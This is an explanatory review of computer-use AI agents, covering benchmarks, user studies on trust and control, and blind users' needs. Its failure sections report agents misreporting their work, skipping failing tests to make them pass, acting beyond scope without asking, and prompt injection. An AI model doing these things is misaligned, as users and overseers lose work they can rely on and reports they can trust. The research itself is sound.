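# Trust, auditability and user control in AI agents that operate a computer

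## What does a person hand over to an agent that operates their computer?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by observing a computer's interface and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it in the same programs the user would have used, such as the browser, the mail program or the file manager. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered developers an early version in October 2024. Jackson reported in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (2024) that it was slow and expensive and could not yet scroll or drag effectively. Two years later, OpenAI presents its model GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, draft summaries in the user's email, and install and test software.

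When users delegate a task to an agent, they also give it the authority to act for them in carrying it out. This authority is easier to overlook than the task they just typed, because most of it comes from access that already existed on the computer, such as open folders and signed-in accounts.

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper tells an agent to sort 40 invoices into client folders and email a reminder to 12 clients. The agent takes 150 actions and reports that it has finished, but it has put one invoice in the wrong folder and sent one reminder to the wrong client. Once the bookkeeper knows about the misplaced invoice, she can move it back in a few seconds, but she cannot take back the email.

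### How the agent works

The agent runs in a loop. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for a test suite that covers desktop computers, phones and the web. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction and an observation of the machine's current state, then produces one action. A controller checks that the action is valid and carries it out, and the agent receives a new observation.

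An agent most often observes the computer through screenshots. It may also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of controls, with their names, roles and states, that an operating system or browser exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. On the web, it may also read the structure of the page itself. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots in their experiments because every platform can supply them, whereas some applications expose an incomplete accessibility tree or none. However, an agent can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots, a weakness that Jackson noted in the 2024 version.

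*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the agent as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, written π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). Here aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the latest observation, hₜ is the agent's internal record of the task so far, g is the user's goal and c is the set of constraints on it. In the invoice case, g is the sorting and the reminders, c might include "leave last year's folders alone", and hₜ must record that the agent has already filed, say, 23 invoices. If hₜ is wrong, the agent may repeat or skip work even when it reads every screen correctly.

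An agent's actions vary in size: it can drag 40 files one at a time or move them all with a single typed command. Chen and colleagues point out that large actions are often faster and leave better logs, but a mistake in one has wider effects. Small actions carry a different risk because they depend on aim and timing. If a dialog box opens between the screenshot and the click, the click lands on something the agent never saw.

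The loop ends when the agent outputs "done" or "fail", or when it reaches a limit on steps or time. The same model that chose the other actions also produces "done", and in the invoice case it does so while both errors remain. Shen and colleagues therefore disregard "done" in scoring. Their software opens the finished documents and databases and checks their contents. The bookkeeper has no such software, so the work goes unchecked unless she inspects it herself.

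### The authority that comes with the task

A chatbot given the same job would have returned a list of invoices with suggested folders and 12 draft emails. The bookkeeper would then have moved the files and sent the emails herself, with a chance to notice the wrong name each time. Chen and colleagues similarly write that a mistake in dialogue often stays in the text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money unintentionally.

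What an agent can reach depends on how it is set up. An agent that runs under the user's own account on the user's own machine can generally open, change and delete whatever the user can. If the browser is signed in to a mail service or a bank, the agent can act there too, and the service will usually treat its clicks as the account holder's. If the browser fills in saved passwords, the agent can also get into sites where the user is signed out, without learning the passwords. An agent that can install software can leave behind a program that keeps running after the agent has stopped. This is one kind of persistent change, meaning a change that remains after the task ends. Moved files and new settings are others. An agent confined to a separate virtual computer, with one folder and one mail account, can reach far less.

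The bookkeeper meant the agent to use only 40 files and the client folders, and to send only 12 messages to 12 particular people. These intended actions and resources were her scope for the task. Her mail program does not enforce that scope and will send any message to any address. The misdirected reminder was therefore outside her scope but within the agent's permissions, so nothing on the machine blocked it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system then exercises, and most technical safeguards act between those two steps. A safeguard cannot rely on the size of an action, because a single click can confirm an irreversible deletion.

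The agent reads the user's request, but it also reads web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote. The model has to interpret all of it, and can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. Even the bookkeeper's modest task carries this risk, because an invoice comes from outside.

The makers of these systems have known of the problem from the start; Jackson listed it among the main vulnerabilities of the 2024 release. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes more recent defenses. Google trains the model against such attacks and offers business customers two optional safeguards, one that requires the user's confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions and one that halts the task when it detects an injected instruction. Google also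 recommends isolating the agent and having a person oversee it, which suggests that the training is not enough by itself.

Injection also makes an error harder to explain afterwards. If the agent sends a reminder to the wrong person, the message looks the same in the "sent" folder whether the agent confused two similar names or followed an instruction in an invoice. To tell which happened, the bookkeeper needs provenance, the link from an action to what prompted it.

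### Trust, watching and permission

Trust is an attitude of the user, and trustworthiness is a property of the agent. A user can trust an agent more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. A bookkeeper who trusts too much never opens the folders, while one who trusts too little checks all 40 invoices by hand and saves little work by delegating. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the agent's reliability on the task at hand, would serve her better. It has to vary by task because an agent may be excellent at moving files and poor at telling apart two clients with the same surname.

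A person can get the evidence by watching the agent work or by auditing it afterwards. Someone who watches can in principle stop the wrong email before it goes, but has to follow 150 actions, and watching in the ordinary sense requires being able to see the screen. Auditing requires auditability, which means that a person can establish afterwards what an agent did, to what, under whose authority and why. Auditors usually work from an action trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's observations and actions during the task. An audit can find the misfiled invoice in time to correct it, but it can find the wrong email only after the agent has sent it, when the most the person can do is apologise.

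Permission is also less than control. A permission prompt is a request from the agent or its software for the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. The bookkeeper might approve "send 12 reminders" and then be unable to stop the batch after the third. Control includes steering the agent, stopping it, and takeover, in which the user resumes direct control of the mouse, keyboard or browser mid-task. She could have all of these without the agent ever asking her for permission, but she would then have to notice problems herself.

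The disagreement about how much to hand over to an agent predates current systems. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated it at two conferences, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts under the title *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects, sees the result at once and can reverse it. He argued that people want to predict what their software will do and feel responsible for the outcome. Maes did not dispute that the user should stay in charge, but she argued that computers gave people more tasks and information than they could manage by hand, and that software that learned a user's habits should take over some of the work.

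Both positions remain convincing. As Maes argued, people would rather not drag 40 invoices themselves if a machine could do it properly. But a computer-use agent works through the windows and icons that Shneiderman championed, and the immediate feedback that made them safe for a person now goes to the agent. Shneiderman also required that the user be able to reverse an action, which is impossible once the agent has clicked "send".

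### How reliable the agents are in late 2026

The bookkeeper needs a number to judge how much to trust the agent, but the published numbers are easy to misread. The most demanding widely reported test is OSWorld 2.0, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes one task in which the agent must submit an expense claim. The agent has to extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a new message that arrives while it is working.

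Evaluators score each task against a list of checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and report two results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines full completion as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent satisfies per task. For N tasks with scores sᵢ between 0 and 1, *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, calculates the partial score as 100 × Σsᵢ / N and full completion as 100 times the number of tasks with sᵢ = 1, divided by N. If an evaluator gave the invoice task one equal checkpoint for each of the 40 invoices and 12 reminders, an agent that got 50 of the 52 right would have a partial score of 96%, but the task would count as a failure in full completion.

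In June 2026 the benchmark's makers reported a best result of 20.6% full completion, from Claude Opus 4.8. Later models have done much better. The highest full-completion figure on *OSWorld 2.0*, a public leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which supported the project, is 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting. The leaderboard also lists 31.43% for the same model at the same setting, without explaining the difference. The newest partial scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports 89.3% for that model on a revised test, OSWorld 2.1, but gives no full-completion figure.

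| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Test and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | OSWorld 2.0; *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | OSWorld 2.0; Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | OSWorld 2.0; Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OSWorld 2.0; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 79.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set; Anthropic |
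| Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 81.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set; Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 87.2% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set; Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set; Anthropic |

The rows do not form a single ranking. GPT-6 Astra gains seven points between its two rows, although the model is the same. Steel, which tracks published scores, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report only the offline subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks in the August release. Several of the figures also come from companies whose own models are being compared. The field is also moving quickly. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to November 9, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*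 (2026) reports that OpenAI followed with a successor to GPT-6 Astra on November 17.

The missing full-completion figures cannbe inferred from the partial scores, because a run with a higher partial score can complete fewer tasks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, one run of Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 73.11% and completes 33.33% of tasks, while another, at a lower effort setting, scores 68.92% and completes 36.89%. Fable 5.2 very probably completes more long tasks than its predecessors did, but its partial score of 89.3% does not show how many more.

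Agents do better on shorter tasks. On OS-Omni, where a person needs about 68 steps and a little over three minutes per task, the best agent completes 68.5% of tasks and people complete 77.3%. Results vary widely by operating system. The leading agents beat people on Linux, but the best agent on macOS succeeds only 54.2% of the time, more than 25 points below the human success rate on that system.

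How agents fail matters as much as how often. The June analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* found that they handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped verification. Under 7% of their effort went to finding and repairing their own errors. The analysis covered last spring's models, and newer ones may check themselves more. But both benchmarks score completion by the final state of the machine, regardless of how the agent reached it, and OSWorld 2.0 audits safety separately. An agent could open a folder that the bookkeeper never meant it to touch, leave everything in order, and still receive full marks for completion.

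## What do users want from such an agent, and what goes wrong for them?

The bookkeeper would probably object if the agent looked through her payroll records while sorting the invoices, but a completion score would not reflect that objection. To learn what users care about, researchers have asked people to judge agents at work, interviewed users, and collected their complaints.

### When users do the judging

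In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set the tasks and judge the results. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu Linux, sets up the desktop with files or websites, and types a request. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical virtual computers. The user watches the recordings side by side, marks each run as correct or incorrect, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents.

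To rank the agents, they fitted a strength β for each one to all the votes. The probability that agent L beats agent R is exp(β_L) / (exp(β_L) + exp(β_R)). They then converted each strength to Elo points, the scale used in chess, with E = 400 log₁₀(e^β) + 1000. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points, 27 ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so users should prefer it in about 54% of direct comparisons. Its 338-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last, corresponds to an expected seven wins in about eight comparisons.

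The users' ranking differs from the benchmark rankings. Users ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet above OpenAI's Operator and another agent, UI-TARS-1.5, but it ranked below both on two benchmarks of web tasks. CoAct-1, which can write code and call other software as well as click, had a reported success rate of 60.1% on one version of OSWorld, but users judged only 41.8% of its runs correct and it came fifth, although on just 110 votes.

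The kind of task explains part of the difference. Users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the requests by whether they resembled OSWorld tasks, the agents ranked differently in the two groups. So a reversal in the ranking does not prove that users value something other than success.

Success mattered most to users. Agents with more correct runs won more votes, and when both agents succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the faster or shorter run. But UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator finished just 28 points apart, even though users marked 49.9% of UI-TARS-1.5's runs correct and only 37.4% of Operator's. The researchers examined 100 cases more closely and found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to repair its own mistakes.

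Users also favored agents that asked them one or two questions, which had higher win rates than agents that asked none or many. This is a correlation, and the requests that prompted questions may have differed from the rest. But a question would plausibly help when a 17-word request leaves out the name of the file.

The voters could judge only what the recordings showed. When CoAct-1 chose the wrong tool or a tool call failed, the recording did not show the error itself. The voters also did not have their own mail or money at risk. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent now.

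### What people want to see and control

Votes show which run a person preferred, but researchers have to ask the person why. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to do this at Apple in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. They first reviewed nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including Operator and Anthropic's computer-use tool, by watching demonstrations and using each available agent for half an hour. They then showed a draft list of design questions to eight designers, engineers and researchers, and revised it.

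The resulting taxonomy has four parts and 21 subdivisions:

- User query covers how people state a task, how precisely they put it, and what happens when a request is ambiguous.
- Explainability covers what the agent shows of its actions, reasoning, plan and progress, and whether the user can look back at them later.
- User control covers stopping the agent, takeover, returning to an earlier step, editing the plan and approving risky actions.
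- Mental model covers what the user believes about the agent's abilities, its reach and its risks.

The bookkeeper's mental model includes the assumption that the agent can tell two similar client names apart. Cheng and colleagues did not rate any design as good or bad, because they considered the field too young for firm rules. Their taxonomy is best read as a checklist of decisions that every agent designer makes, deliberately or not.

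To see how these decisions affect people, they ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden researcher plays the part of the automated system. Twenty employees of their own company typed requests into a chat window, and a researcher in another room carried them out with a mouse and keyboard. The participants learned only afterwards that no software was doing the work. Half booked a holiday home on Airbnb and half shopped on Apple's website.

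The researcher followed a script that included failures. Some requests were ambiguous, such as a trip to "Springfield", a name shared by several places. In one task the "agent" got stuck in a loop because the option did not exist, and in another it finished normally but had selected the wrong dates or warranty. In a risky task, it paid for a reservation or opened a chat with customer service. Participants could press a button to interrupt it at any time.

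Users wanted to be able to see everything on the screen. Seeing the cursor move gave them a sense of control and taught them what the agent could do. One designer said that watching the agent scroll would show whether it had looked at the whole list of homes or only the first six. But watching every step in daily life would save little time, and many users expected to do something else while the agent worked. They then wanted a progress indicator, a notice if something went wrong, and a short summary at the end.

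How much detail participants wanted depended partly on familiarity. They were comfortable letting the agent carry out a task on a website they knew well, but on an unfamiliar one they wanted intermediate steps, explanations and pauses, even when little was at stake. One engineer said he would want the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card, because he had never done it himself, although he did not consider the task high-stakes. Familiarity with the agent mattered too. Some participants wanted to see a plan mainly when the agent was new to them or had not done that kind of task before, and one expected people to let it pay for a pizza once it had done so correctly a few times.

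When the stakes were higher, participants wanted control more than explanation. They consistently wanted the agent to ask for explicit permission before doing anything irreversible, and some would set the threshold by the amount of money involved. They did not want to be asked at every step. One engineer wanted the agent to log in, enter the payment method and prepare everything, then stop just before the final click. When a task involved contacting another person, participants wanted the agent to hand control back even if the user had walked away.

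Participants also worried about the agent making assumptions without telling them. When a request was ambiguous, some were happy for the agent to guess if the possible interpretations led to similar results. Others objected to any guess while they were still exploring. One designer imagined looking for product A, landing on product B, and never learning that A was there. In that case, the user could not correct the agent because she would not know it had made a choice.

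Participants wanted to see the agent's reasoning where it had made a decision for them, but not reports of steps that involved no choice, such as clicking the only button on a page. They also wanted it to point out any departure from a plan they had approved. Some suggested that the agent could guess better by consulting their calendar or past behavior, but they wanted to give permission for that as well. An agent that asks fewer questions may therefore need more information about its user.

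Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent looped or made a mistake, and most often wanted to follow up with a new instruction. One warned that the button was "definitely not enough" for someone not staring at the screen. Others wanted the screen to make a takeover obvious, for example by dimming, and wanted a way to return to an earlier decision without starting over. They also wanted to set limits in advance. One participant never wanted the agent to open a health app, and another did not want it to turn on the microphone without asking.

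These wishes come from 20 people who work at a technology company and already knew about such agents. They were talking to colleagues, which may have affected their answers, and a person playing the agent cannot reproduce the speed or the odd mistakes of a real one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they did not examine accessibility, although blind users may need different forms of explanation. The study is good evidence that one person's wishes change with the situation, but it cannot show how common each wish is.

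### Regret over an action that worked

A real agent gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech a reason to want the final click for themselves. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had them complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, browse the web, edit files and send messages. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used an agent of this kind. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

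| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the user first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky about the task, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most still considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and accepts that the work was competent, but regrets that the agent acted without explicit authorization.

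One student admitted having told the agent to send an email, but still thought that it should have waited for a person to review the text. These positions need not conflict, because the student had authorized an email but had not seen the text before it went out. Similarly, a bookkeeper who asks for 12 reminders has not yet approved the text and address of each one.

The ratings depended on more than the stakes. The researchers considered the submission check the most consequential task, since a student could hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment, yet it produced the weakest demand for approval. In that task, the agent only identified the right file and left the last step to the student. The researchers conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. They also caution that the email and the submission check differed in several respects,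 so their experiment cannot show which difference mattered. The email also had the lowest success rating, and doubts about its quality may have lowered trust in that task.

The students wanted to give approval, but not to supervise the agent more closely. They rated the need for supervision between 2.05 and 2.60 on every task, with no significant difference between tasks. So for the email, they wanted the agent to stop at one point for their approval, much as Apple's participants did with payments.

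Harmless actions could also make users uncomfortable. In the scheduling task, the agent's schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised when they came across a file it had saved in their folder. One of them objected that the agent had not mentioned the file.

### What goes wrong in ordinary use

The students met these problems in a 45-minute session. People who use agents every day have reported many more. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, collected 163,487 Reddit posts written by 82,951 people in eight communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the task. An agent that falsely claims to have fixed a bug counts, but one that is only unable to fix it does not.

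The researchers drafted their categories from 120 posts. They then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure that the draft had missed, and reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups, whose initials form the name MANDATE. A second program based on the same model then labeled the whole collection. On 95 posts that the researchers also labeled, nearly all of the program's labels matched theirs (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures they found (recall 0.66).

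It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The table gives each group's share and the most frequent category within it.

| Group | Share | Most frequent category |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Giving a false account of its own actions (10.3%) |
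| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Expressing unwarranted certainty (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group has only one category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The group has only one category |

Deceptive optimization means satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. One user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Misrepresentation is more common, and more troublesome for anyone who relies on the agent's closing message. One agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had not updated one of them.

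The group on autonomy boundaries includes opposite complaints. On these forums, at least, users reported agents taking a consequential step without asking (276 cases) more than three times as often as agents asking needlessly (81 cases).

Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about adherence failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while the share about termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them longer tasks, in which an agent has more opportunity to waste time and money. That is plausible, but a fall in one group's share raises the others' shares even if nothing else changes.

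Almost three-quarters of the collected posts that described a failure came from three communities centered on coding tools. The researchers looked for equally active communities on writing and administrative work but found none. A programmer's agent mostly edits files and runs commands, so the table may understate mistakes typical of clicking through a mail program, such as choosing the wrong recipient. It may also overstate the trouble with software tests and computing costs, which our bookkeeper would rarely face.

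### Why the worst failures may go unnoticed

People post about what annoys or startles them, so a count of complaints does not show how often each failure occurs. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 frequent agent users, 45% of them software engineers and 32% researchers. They asked each participant to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Each participant then read short stories illustrating five of the 23 categories, and 14 to 17 people rated each category.

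Unaided memory was a poor guide to which failures people had experienced. Before reading the stories, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After reading them, at least one person recognized each of the 23 from experience. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered the user or apologized excessively, 13 had encountered one, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the categories, the number of people who recognized a failure had almost no correlation with the number who had recalled it (−0.06) or with how often people complained about it on Reddit (0.03).

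Designers who rely on asking users "What went wrong for you?" will therefore hear about a narrow and unrepresentative set of problems. Asking users whether they recognize a failure from a story has weaknesses too. A well-told story may persuade them that something similar happened to them, and no story can remind them of a failure they never noticed. Only one person in 14 reported that an agent had exposed information, which could mean that agents rarely leak data or that users rarely find out. The survey gives some support to the second explanation, because people reported more experience of failures they considered easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46).

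The central result is that the failures people judged more severe were generally those they judged harder to notice. Participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated the average ratings for each of 23 categories of failure and ranked the categories by severity and by ease of noticing. Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was −0.61 (p = 0.002).

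Bypassing a security control had the highest severity score, at 4.24. The failures that participants expected to be hard to catch included this one, taking a consequential step without asking, and giving a false account of what the agent had done. Severity was much lower for asking needlessly (1.93) and for misstating which tools the agent had (1.83).

Both ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether the participants would have caught these failures. The cause is also unclear. People may fear a failure because it is hidden, or the most harmful failures may happen to leave little trace on the screen. Experience could also contribute, since people who had encountered a failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than people who had not. But this effect, between 0.6 and 0.84 points of severity, is too small to explain the whole result, because the category averages ranged over more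 than two points.

If the participants are right, watching the screen protects people best against the least serious failures. The bookkeeper would see that an agent had stalled on one invoice, but she would be much less likely to notice that it had sent a client's file to another service or falsely reported filing 40 invoices.

When asked what they would change after a failure, participants who had experienced one most often proposed better instructions (36% of their suggestions). They tended to restrict permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and to check the work by hand after it misrepresented something. Participants who had only imagined a failure proposed changing permissions more often.

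A failure could be rated as minor and still take a lot of work to fix. One participant listed every line of code that the agent had changed, discarded all the changes and made the correction by hand, yet called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Programmers may take such failures calmly because they have tools that list and reverse changes to code, while the bookkeeper has no equivalent for a batch of sent emails.

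### What users need

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 289 US adults with some experience of AI each considered nine of 45 imagined tasks. Many wanted an agent to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional tasks.

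Communication is also the area where Virginia Tech's students most wanted the agent to ask first. People may be glad to let an agent write an email but still want to decide when it goes out. Yet when Wheeler and colleagues asked an open question about how the agent should do the task, respondents explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. The two groups answered different questions, but the contrast suggests that people may not think to ask for a preview until an agent has acted without one.

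The studies provide evidence for five user needs. None of the researchers observed people delegating work in their own accounts, with their own money or reputation at risk. The behavioral evidence consists of votes, button presses, and repairs that people reported afterwards.

- **Correct work, with a question when the request is unclear.** This has the best behavioral support, because users voted for agents that succeeded and for those that asked once or twice. Apple's participants also said that they wanted to know when the agent was guessing.
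- **A preview and a final say before an irreversible action that others will see.** This rests on stated wishes, though the students expressed theirs just after a real agent had sent an email. No one tested whether they would have read the preview carefully.
- **A way to stop and redirect the agent.** Many of Apple's participants used the interrupt button when something went wrong. Their interest in takeover and in returning to an earlier step is a stated wish.
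- **Limits on what the agent can reach.** This is mainly a stated wish. Experienced users also proposed tighter permissions after an agent had overstepped, but they more often changed their instructions.
- **A truthful account of what the agent did, for people who were not watching.** Apple's participants asked for a summary, and the students disliked finding an unannounced file. Experienced users reported checking the work themselves after an agent had misled them, so a summary that the agent writes about itself may not be enough.

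## What do blind and other disabled users need from these agents?

The evidence for these needs comes almost entirely from people who could watch the agent work. A blind bookkeeper would gain more from delegating the 40 invoices, because sorting them by hand would take her longer, but she would also have a harder time finding the one in the wrong folder.

### Why the gain and the risk are both larger

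Most blind people work with a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of an interface or sends them to a braille display. They normally control it from the keyboard. It presents one item at a time, but most programs are designed to be viewed all at once and operated with a mouse. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users therefore have to memorize shortcuts and remember what they heard earlier. They can miss a change elsewhere on the screen, and an accidental shift of focus can leave them unsure how to get back. When they cannot find an option, they may not know whether it is absent or the screen reader cannot reach it.

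An agent can replace much of this searching with a one-sentence request. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025, *Morae*) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week, then interviewed them about a few of the tasks they had tried. On those tasks, participants succeeded 40% of the time with the agent and 25% with a screen reader alone. They took 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 with the screen reader alone.

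During the same week, the agent reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers found that it had completed only 189 (39%) correctly. It had failed at 113. In the other 182, the user had left something open, such as a travel date or a choice between equally cheap bottles of sparkling water, and the agent had settled it without asking. In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in the interviews, participants had not realized that they had a choice. A stronger model would reduce the 113 failures, but it would still have to ask about preferences the user had not stated, such as which flavor of water to buy.

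A sighted shopper might notice the other bottles in passing, but a blind shopper has to return to the slow interface she was trying to avoid, and sometimes she cannot do even that. OpenAI's Operator worked in a remote browser and showed the user a stream of images, which screen readers cannot read. Ten other blind or low-vision people who compared agents rated their awareness of the results at 4.6 out of 7 with Operator and 6.4 with the team's own agent, which played a distinct sound for each kind of action and confirmed when it had finished.

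### Three weeks of everyday tasks

The most detailed evidence on desktop work comes from Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*. They built OLLA, a program that lets a blind person use an existing AI model as a computer-use agent. The user opens OLLA with a keyboard shortcut and gives a command. The model works from both screenshots and the accessibility tree. OLLA gives audio feedback after each action and at the end, and the user can review the steps with a screen reader. The agent itself did not have to work through a screen reader. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) found that agents perform worse when they have to do so.

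Eight blind people aged 24 to 68 installed OLLA on their own Windows computers and used it for three weeks. They gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. Many commands were variants of the same request, so the researchers counted 304 distinct tasks. The researchers had encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day, so participants may have invented some tasks to meet the target.

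The agent used GPT-5 throughout the three weeks. The researchers later ran the same commands on four other models, reopening the application each time. Four annotators performed every task themselves to find the fewest steps it required, then graded each attempt. The last column of the table covers only the partly completed attempts and gives the average of c/r, where r is the number of steps required and c is the number the agent completed before it went wrong.

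| Model | Success | Partial completion | Failure | Steps completed in partial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), and GPT-5 had worked under different conditions, on the participants' own machines. About a third of attempts with every model stopped partway, which is a more useful result. A document that the agent has partly changed can be worse than one it never touched, because the user has to work out which parts it changed.

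Agents available in late 2026 would probably have higher success rates than these. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that do much better on long desktop tasks. The researchers have published the commands and traces needed to rerun the test, which would show how much of that improvement carries over to commands like these.

The annotators also labeled what had gone wrong, and one attempt could have several labels. GPT-5 had 597 unsuccessful attempts, 431 of them partly completed.

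| What the agent did | GPT-5 attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on a control that was not there | 147 of 597 | Looked for "Protect Document" on Word's Home tab when it was on the Review tab |
| Missed an option behind another menu | 128 of 597 | Could set narrow margins, but could not find the dialog for custom ones |
| Followed a familiar procedure and ignored the screen | 102 of 597 | Went to the Review tab to insert a comment when the button was on the Home tab |
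| Fell back on a default | 68 of 597 | Chose the first pie chart on offer when the user had asked for a 3D one |
| Lost track of what came before | 61 of 597 | Created a new Excel sheet, then could not tell which sheet to return to |
| Did half of a task that spanned two programs | 44 of 597 | Copied a chart in Excel but did not paste it into Word |
| Garbled a precise instruction | 35 of 597 | Wrote a wrong formula when asked to average cells B2 to B10 |
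| Dropped one of several requirements | 89 of 431 partial | Changed the font to Arial but did not change the size to 14 |
| Did not know when to stop | 76 of 431 partial | Went on adding sheets after creating the one the user wanted |

Several of these errors are easy to see but difficult to notice with a screen reader. A paragraph sounds the same in 11-point type as in 14-point, so a blind user has to ask the screen reader about the formatting to discover that the size is wrong. A false report can also do lasting harm. In one Word task, the agent could not find the custom margins option and told the user that it did not exist. Someone who cannot scan the menu might believe this and stop trying.

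Success also varied by program. GPT-5 completed 65% of the commands in Calculator but only 35% in OneNote, where it sometimes followed procedures learned from Word. A user who came to trust the agent in one program could easily trust it too much in another. But after the agent failed at advanced formatting in Word, some participants avoided similar editing in OneNote, which was wise because GPT-5 succeeded less often there.

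### What participants withheld and what they asked for

Some participants never gave OLLA tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. Others stopped trying a kind of task after it failed repeatedly. The success rates therefore cover only tasks that people were willing to delegate, and they would probably have been lower if participants had persisted with the tasks that kept failing. The withheld tasks also matter because they are often private, so they may be the ones a person least wants to ask a neighbor or colleague for help with.

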